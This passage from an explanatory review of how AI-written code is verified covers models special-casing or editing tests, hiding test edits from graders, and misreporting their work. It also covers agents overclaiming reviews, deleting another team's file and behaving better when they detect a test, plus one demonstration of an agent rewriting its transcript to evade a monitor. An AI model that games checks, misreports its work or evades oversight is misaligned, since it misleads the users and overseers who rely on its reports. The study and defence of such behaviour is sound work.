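A small pilot with the open model Qwen3.5-4B had similar results. The model called an impossible task "done" in 13 of 36 runs, but disclosed the problem in all 13. In nine of those runs, it had changed the contradictory test and reported the change, for example as fixing a typo. When the instructions prohibited editing tests and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs.

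Other models have been less open about cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which five leading models all cheated on security tasks and most would not admit it when asked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the AI researcher peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its own solutions falsely, with numbers slightly different from those in the code. The difference was big enough to hide a cheat, and peralice at first thought the grader had raised a false alarm. Asking for a report takes almost no effort and worked every time in Ghosh's main experiment, but a verifier that relies on the answer has to trust the AI.

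#### What caught the cheats

A model grader, another copy of Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats, whether it read the full log or only the final report, where the agent had already disclosed the cheating. It also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, each for something the agent had actually done. In three of them, the agent had fitted its code to a faulty original test.

A set of fixed rules caught only 27. The main rule searched the code for values copied from the tests, as in `if n == 99`. Many special cases contain no such value. For example, an agent can write a branch for all lists of zeros, or adjust a formula until it gives the altered result. Ghosh had expected the rules to catch cheats that the grader missed, but they caught none of those.

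The grader also did well on 140 cheats that Ghosh scripted, some of which hid the copied values in encoded text. This is better than the 86–89% that the 2025 monitors achieved on the same kind of task. The result may not carry over to larger programs, where those monitors did much worse, or to an AI that is trying to deceive the grader. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found a model grader highly effective, but only in unambiguous cases.

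A grader can only catch what appears in the records it reads. In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible assertion in the test file, ran the tests and then put the assertion back. This left no trace in the final files and showed up only in the log. In a separate demonstration, a scripted agent rewrote its own transcript to remove two actions. A simple keyword program used in place of the grader then missed both actions, but the signed log still contained them.

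Ghosh then gave Sonnet the same opportunity in 40 runs. Sonnet never touched its transcript, and apparently never looked for it. It cheated only once, on tasks from the same set as before. The new instructions required a written report and test logs, and half of the runs mentioned a reviewer. Several things had changed at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but it shows again how much the cheating rate depends on the setup.

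#### Limits of the study

All the tasks ask for a single function, all three main models come from one company, and the grader belongs to the same family as the agents. Ghosh tested the added sentences only on Sonnet, with one wording for each idea. The service used to run the models hid their reasoning, so it is unknown why they cheated. About a fifth of the runs under ordinary instructions reached the 30-turn limit, and some of those might have ended in a cheat if given more turns. The samples are also small, and the 95% intervals for the cheating rates of Opus (1.2% to 6.3%) and Haiku (0.5% to 5.9%) overlap too much to show which of the two cheats less.

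### Cheating on tasks with an honest solution

Models also cheat on tasks that they could solve properly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed this out in June 2025. In one of its examples, which Zhong and colleagues cite, a model tricked the scoring software by replacing the function that returns the current time.

Cheats of this kind are hard to count, because a correct solution can also pass. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two ways of finding them, a language model that read the records of runs and a rule that picked out runs with suspiciously high scores. Of the five cheats the two methods found between them in the sample, the language model missed one and the score rule missed two. METR concluded that its count might be a significant underestimate.

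METR also found it surprisingly unclear what should count as cheating. In many runs of one programming task, for instance, the agent wrongly assumed somebody had given it the answers to the contest questions it was working on. An agent that assumes this may believe it is allowed to use the answers.

METR (2025) released MALT, a set of labelled records, that October to help others test their monitors. The full collection covers 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. It includes both unprompted runs and runs in which METR prompted the model to misbehave, so the share of runs with cheating is not an estimate of how often models cheat.

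Reports from users do not give a rate either. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 45 of them as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks drew none. Users also can't report special cases in the code that they don't notice.

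In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the tracker's figures for other models, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

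Besides code fitted to tests, the tracker counts agents that cross a boundary they should respect or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that writes few special cases could therefore still have a high rate on the tracker because it deletes the wrong files. The figures are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

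### Whether stronger models cheat more

In late 2025, more capable models seemed to cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that this was generally true on SWE-bench, with GPT-5 as their main example. Stronger models are better at finding shortcuts as well as solutions, and tricks such as creating an object that compares as equal to everything take some skill. NIST, the US standards agency, links the problem to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including exploiting loopholes.

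The pattern had exceptions even then. The newer and more capable Claude models in ImpossibleBench cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. More exceptions had appeared by late 2026. In Ghosh's study, the mid-sized Sonnet cheated far more than either the larger Opus or the smaller Haiku. Haiku passed 57 of 60 original tasks, so its low rate does not come from an inability to write working code. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's strongest public model has the lowest rate. In Faisal's figures, newer models from other companies also cheated less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

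The most likely explanation is that ability determines which cheats a model can carry out, while training determines how often it uses them. The Qwen Team's experiment supports this, since penalising shortcuts during training almost eliminated them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates as low as 0%. So a strong model doesn't necessarily cheat often, and the best models of late 2026 cheat less on most published tests.

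It is less certain how far that improvement extends beyond the tests. In one of peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when there are signs of a test, its results on any recognisable test will be too favourable. The result is preliminary, as peralice stresses, and the line might simply work as a reminder to behave, as "This session is recorded" did for Sonnet.

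A single model's cheating rate also varies widely from test to test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible tasks and in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anyone using such a figure needs to know how closely the test resembles the work they plan to give the model.

When users don't trust an AI, whether the verifier would catch a special case matters more than how often the AI writes one on average. A competent special case always passes visible tests. Hidden tests with correct expected values catch it whenever they cover the affected input, and every altered task in Ghosh's study came with such tests.

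## Code that passes fair tests and is still wrong

A program can go wrong on inputs that no test covers even when nobody has fitted it to the tests. Suppose somebody asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and an AI writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. It returns 8 for `[3, 8, 5]` and 41 for `[41]`, and would pass any other test that uses only positive numbers. For `[-4, -9]` it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and neither number exceeds it. The code contains no trick, and the tests are fair, since every correct function passes them, but none of them uses a list of only negative numbers.

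### Test coverage

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The single test `largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8` runs every line of the function above. It also takes the `if` both ways, because 3 and 8 each exceed the best number so far and 5 does not. The test reaches 100% coverage without exposing the error, because coverage measures only which lines ran, not whether they work for other values.

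Low coverage is still a useful warning, because no test can reveal an error in a line that never runs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an AI-written repair to SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. The new code was meant to handle an error called `SympifyError`, but nothing in the code defined that name. Python looks up the name only if an error occurs at that point, and none of the tests caused one, so the repair passed.

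### Differential testing

Another way to look for errors is differential testing, which compares the new program with one that people already trust. It has five steps.

1. Choose a trusted version. For `largest`, that could be Python's built-in function `max`.
2. Generate many inputs, either at random or aimed at the parts of the code most likely to be wrong.
3. Run both programs on every input.
4. Keep the inputs on which the results differ.
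5. For each difference, work out which program is wrong, or whether the specification allows both results.

Nobody has to write down expected values, so a computer can make thousands of comparisons in seconds. The choice of inputs still matters. In random lists of five whole numbers between −100 and 100, about 3% contain only negative numbers, so a hundred lists would expose the error in `largest` about 95% of the time. With twenty numbers in each list, fewer than one list in a million is all negative, so a hundred lists would almost certainly miss the error.

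The last step takes judgement. Given an empty list, `largest` returns 0 while `max` stops with an error message. The request for "the largest number in a list" doesn't settle which is right.

Differential testing works best on rewrites of existing programs, because the old version can serve as the trusted one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task of this kind from another benchmark. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. Hidden tests compare the replacement's answers with the original's on many kinds of network and check that it runs at least 5,000 times faster. People who ask for a program that does something new usually have no trusted version to compare it with.

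### The PatchDiff study

SWE-bench, the set of software repairs that ImpossibleBench altered, provides a trusted version for every task. Each task is based on an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that a person has already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and others check that the rest of the program still works. Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness.

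Wang and colleagues took the repairs, or patches, that three AI tools had written for these 500 tasks, and kept the 877 that passed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing tests, except those that gave unstable results or only checked the layout of the code. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One changed how Django encodes the data it keeps about a user's visit, in a way that Django's own decoder could not handle.

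They then built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool, to compare each AI patch with the human one. PatchDiff first selects up to ten functions that the project's tests call and that lead to the changed code. For each function, a language model reads both patches and writes tests intended to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

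| AI tool | Patches that passed SWE-bench's tests | Of these, failed the project's other tests | Of these, behaved differently from the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 |

PatchDiff found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and most of those patches had passed all the developers' tests too. In one example from SymPy, a faulty check for imaginary coordinates crashed the program when it created an ordinary point such as (1, 2) while a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, which stopped the crash and passed the tests. PatchDiff then generated a test that tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly rejected the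 point, but CodeStory's version created it.

#### How many of the patches were wrong

A patch can differ from the human one and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be wrong and four to be right. Half of the 22 had passed all the developers' tests. Eleven of the 22 fixed the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's patch did, and six fixed only part of the issue.

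They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not give enough detail. In one, saving a chart to a file caused an error in the plotting library Matplotlib. Both the human's patch and the AI's stopped the error, but only the human's kept the chart's drawing surface available after reloading. Nobody had written down whether it should be.

To estimate the total, Wang and colleagues assumed that 28.6% of all 260 suspicious patches, or about 74, were wrong. They added 23 that had failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff found no difference, for a total of about 97 wrong patches among the 877 that passed, or 11.0%. On this estimate, the errors had inflated the three tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2).

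The 11% figure is probably too low for these tools. The calculation counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all of them were wrong, the same method would give about 31%. The calculation also misses any error that PatchDiff's tests did not trigger, and those tests came from GPT-4o mini, a small model even in early 2025.

The 11% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that the tests accepted, was about 97 of 720, or 13%, if all 623 failed attempts were wrong. If some of those 623 were right, the rate was higher.

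### Tests that reject correct code

Later audits found that SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

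In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on one way of writing the solution, which was the most common flaw. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a human patch that fixed three.

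OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username check when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required an option, `edit_only`, that the task did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the option from a later version of Django.

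OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but scores kept rising. The testing company Vals AI's archived results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September. A model that passes 97% of the 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. One likely explanation is that the model saw the repairs in training. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its own page, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*.

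In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the flaws again cause correct code to fail, but some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the first round of screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that are too easy to pass produce few failures.

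A test that depends on a detail the request doesn't state rejects correct code. It also favours programs that match the test over programs that match the request, and special-casing is an extreme form of matching the test instead of the request.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into it. They look for errors that the tests miss, but they also reject working code that is badly written. Several researchers have used maintainers' decisions as a stricter standard than the tests.

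METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the AI patches against that rate instead of 100%. Even against that lower baseline, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

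METR's figure of half is much higher than the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated, mainly because the two studies counted different things. METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, and only the first two make a patch wrong. Quality complaints were especially common for GPT-5. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and more capable models may do better.

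The maintainers also reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in most of the tasks it examined, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks first, so a larger share of their remaining failures comes from faulty tests.

#### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that automatically grades new patches by the maintainers' standard. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Other patches are scored on the full list, which includes lesser matters such as readability.

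Several checks go beyond ordinary tests. If the agent has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the repair has not detected the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how much it may add. A language model also adjusts the tests to match the names the agent chose, so that the grader doesn't reject code over a name like `get_annotation`. This makes the benchmark fairer, but the result depends partly on whether the model adjusts the tests correctly.

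Each maintainer also tested their own tasks by writing a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and trying to get it accepted, then writing a valid solution unlike the standard one and checking that it passed. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. Trying to write wrong code that passes is a direct test of soundness, but it shows only that these particular people, helped by Devin, could think of no more ways to get wrong code accepted.

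A patch can fail FrontierCode even when the program behaves correctly. One task asked for a function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Cognition made the standard stricter in October 2026 with FrontierCode 2.0, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both. A patch that fixes only the reported bug would pass tests that follow the issue's wording.

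Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out two weeks after the benchmark, and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. At its highest effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below.

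These scores are averages of partial marks, so Fable's 49.1% does not mean that 50.9% of its patches were wrong. Scores still depend heavily on the standard, since leading models pass more than 95% of SWE-bench Verified, but none had reached 50% on a benchmark that also checks whether patches meet a maintainer's unstated expectations.

### Code that works but is insecure

Most tests check that a program does what users want with normal inputs. Security depends on how the program handles inputs chosen by an attacker, and a fair sample of normal use may include none of these.

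Django's username check used to accept names that ended with a line break. It compared each new name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few other characters. The `$` was supposed to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a line break at the end. If nothing else removed the line break, an attacker could register "alice" followed by a line break, which would look the same on screen as another user's "alice". The check would still pass a test suite with hundreds of ordinary names, valid and invalid. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

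Code that people wrote and a project's maintainers accepted can still be insecure. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in code that one project was using. Human reviewers confirmed it, and Cognition told the maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project made, often because the checks had turned up rare cases that the original got wrong. Errors in accepted code are also a problem for differential testing, which does not reveal an error that the trusted version shares.

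### What more tests can and cannot do

Adding tests helps. Wang and colleagues caught 68 wrong patches just by running tests that the projects already had, and PatchDiff exposed others that those tests missed. A test that catches one wrong patch can also stay in the suite and catch later patches with the same error.

It is even possible to say how much a large number of passes is worth. Suppose a program goes wrong on a share e of the inputs it meets in use, and the tests draw their inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that n tests all pass is then

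(1 − e)^n

A program that fails once in a thousand uses has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn at random from real use. Passing all 3,000 is therefore good evidence that a program fails less often than that. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests. Few test suites are random samples of real use, though. Programmers usually pick inputs that they expect to cause trouble, which finds errors faster but doesn't give an estimate of how often the program fails in use.

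Large programs are harder to test because their parts affect each other. A program with 30 features has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 groups of three, and an error may appear only when someone uses a particular combination. Most of the evidence here comes from small changes, so the error rates for whole programs could be quite different. The human patches in METR's study, for example, changed about 17 lines on average.

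More tests also can't settle what the requester wanted. Wang and colleagues had both patches, all the tests, the project's code and the written description of the issue, and still could not classify 51 of 77 patches. A test that accepts only the human version would be another test that rejects code for an unstated detail. The remedy is to ask the requester.

All of these estimates concern natural errors, but a hostile AI could choose where to put an error. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 10^22 years. An AI could write a version that is wrong for a single pair of numbers, chosen at random and known only to the AI. Hidden tests would almost certainly miss the error, and so would differential testing against a perfect adder, even with a trillion random inputs. To rule out such an error,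 somebody has to inspect the code itself or prove that the function is right for every input.

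## Code review by people and by other models

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the project adopts it. No feasible number of tests would find the one bad pair in the 64-bit adder, but a reader might notice a line that singles out two numbers and ask what it is for. Reading also exposes honest mistakes. A reader who sees `best = 0` in the `largest` function and thinks of negative numbers can find the error without running the code.

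A reviewer can also check whether code does what the requester wanted, but only if the reviewer knows what that was. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which language models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including an incorrect century rule in a leap-year function. Other functions were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as one that calculated part-year insurance premiums by dividing by 365 instead of using the actual number of days. When four models reviewed code without being told the conventions, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

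### Time, length and the author's explanation

Most reviewers fit reviews around other work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that reviewers there often had to switch between tasks and lacked information about the code surrounding a change. Long programs make both problems worse. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants had up to ten minutes to review a file of about 77 lines. At ten minutes per file of that length, reviewing a program of 100,000 lines would take more than 200 hours, and the reviewer would still have to work out how distant parts affect each other.

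A reviewer who is short of time may read the author's explanation and only skim the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations, even when the explanations are wrong. A language model can write a fluent explanation even for an incorrect program.

### The 2024 experiment on training for approval

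*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people rating a model's outputs. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the first model may learn to produce answers that only look right.

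For the programming part, the researchers used a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, and puzzles that came with about 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each puzzle. They chose this substitute because reviewers in a pilot had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. In a separate task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. The researchers tried two sources of training reward for that task.

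| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although hardly more of them were correct. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra approvals. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests, whereas the earlier ones had typically failed the first. The later wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for passing the full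 set of tests, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

#### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true. When they fixed these faults in one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original training.

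The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human experiments.

The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does, especially to models far more capable than the small ones of 2024. But the 29.6% doesn't depend on the disputed training, because it is the share of wrong programs that students accepted before that training, on the puzzles used for the comparison, when they had ten minutes and could run the code.

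### Later studies of human reviewers

Later experiments also found people poor at spotting errors in a model's work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions about what a piece of code does. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

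Giving people a model's review to start from may not help much either. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, recorded over more than 50 hours. Those who started with an automated review concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time. A better model would point to more useful places, but developers who relied on its review would still tend to miss what it missed.

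### Models as reviewers

Models have become much better at reviewing short programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that GPT-4o judged program correctness accurately 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. The models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Asking them to explain each rejection and propose a fix lowered the share of buggy programs they accepted to 0.8% but raised the share of correct programs they rejected to 5.9%.

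If only one program in twenty was right to begin with, the formula from the second section, applied to the 1.0% and 3.7% rates, implies that about 16% of accepted programs would be wrong. The share was 50% for the verifier in that section's table, which accepted 5% of wrong outputs.

Farrag repeated the study in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had warned that models reject a great deal of correct code and also accept wrong code. In that study, when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Some of those labels were wrong. For one of the three sets of problems, the published checking code defined its assertions but never ran them, so no program could fail them.

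Farrag also looked for counterexamples to every supposedly correct program that a model had rejected under that prompt. This showed that 79 of the programs were faulty, even though they had passed an earlier audit based on the strongest public tests available.

A rejection can also come with evidence that anyone can check in seconds. Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and showed that, given 35 and 21, the function would keep calling itself with 14 and 21 forever. An acceptance can't be backed up this way, because no single example shows that a program is right for all inputs.

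The low error rates may not apply to unfamiliar or longer code. The problems had been public for years, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Farrag also cites a study of hardware designs in which eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

#### Reviews that skip files

Reviews of larger collections of files have gone much worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, three of them on code, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each collection contained one to four planted defects and was short enough for every model to take in at once.

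In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Across all runs, agents missed about half of the planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

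Most misses happened because the agents had not read all the relevant code. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to copies of themselves increased the number of files opened, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require a thorough search, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate the problem for smaller reviews. The behaviour is also unusually easy to guard against, because a program can check the log for which files the reviewer opened, and whoever relies on the review can reject an approval that covers unopened files.

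### Graders, hidden tests and edited test files

A model can also review code to decide whether the author fitted it to the tests. Model graders did this well on Ghosh's special cases. *EvilGenie* (first released in November 2025, revised in May 2026) compared a model grader with two other methods. Gabor and colleagues read the code themselves to settle which method was right.

Researchers took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a file of tests and a script that ran them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit anything in the folder. The researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Most of the problems had an honest solution, unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench. The exceptions were nine ambiguous problems, whose tests contained a mistake or accepted only one of several valid answers.

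The main comparison tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude Code special-cased tests three times, Codex did so once, and Gemini altered the test script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 programs that relied on a shortcut instead of solving the whole problem. Such a program might compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones.

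#### How the three methods did

GPT-5 graded each finished program by reading it alongside the problem. On the unambiguous problems, it caught every known cheat and wrongly flagged one honest solution, which had an adjustable setting. It missed two cheats on an ambiguous problem with a faulty test. The grader could not see the tests, so the special case in those programs may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

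Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Seven of them were cheats, three used shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a rare case. Three of Claude Code's shortcut programs passed every test, including the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little to a grader, although they are cheaper to run and text in the code cannot influence their results.

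That conclusion is about catching cheats. If the goal is correct programs, the four honest failures count in favour of the hidden tests, because those programs were wrong and a grader looking for cheating had no reason to flag them.

Watching for edits to the test files caught no wrong programs on the unambiguous problems. Gemini deleted the test script several times, apparently to tidy up after passing, and its only edit removed a time limit, a change its program turned out not to need. The same method would have caught most of the Claude models' cheats in ImpossibleBench, so its usefulness depends heavily on how a model cheats.

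The evidence behind "no known cheat" is limited, because the researchers found only 12 cheats among the 308 programs used to assess the grader. They read the 27 programs that one of the methods had flagged and spot-checked some of the rest, so they would probably have missed a cheat that got past every method. They also expect graders to do worse on larger programs, as the monitors in ImpossibleBench did.

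#### The detector for GSO

GSO is a set of tasks in which a model must make existing software run faster. Its builders added a detector that also uses GPT-5 but gives it more information: the tests, a human expert's version of the change, the model's version and a description of what counts as cheating. GPT-5 judges each change several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. On average, the detector flagged about 30% of the attempts as cheating, including 18% that had passed the tests for correctness.

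In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a test for whether a list of positions runs in unbroken order. Its version checked only the first, middle and last positions, so it accepts `[0, 1, 2, 7, 4]`, and the software then fetches item 3 instead of item 7. The tests used unbroken, reversed and random lists, and none exposed the error. More tests of the same kinds would probably miss it too, but someone reading the code can see that it never checks the other positions.

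The detector's 30% is much higher than the rate of outright cheating in *EvilGenie*, but the tasks were different and GSO's definition covers many kinds of shortcut. The builders tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged changes by hand, which shows little about how many cheats it missed.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Reviewers often begin with the agent's summary of its work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work. Zhang used Claude Opus 5 to check each transcript for "overselling", which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the transcript supports. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could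 not get to work.

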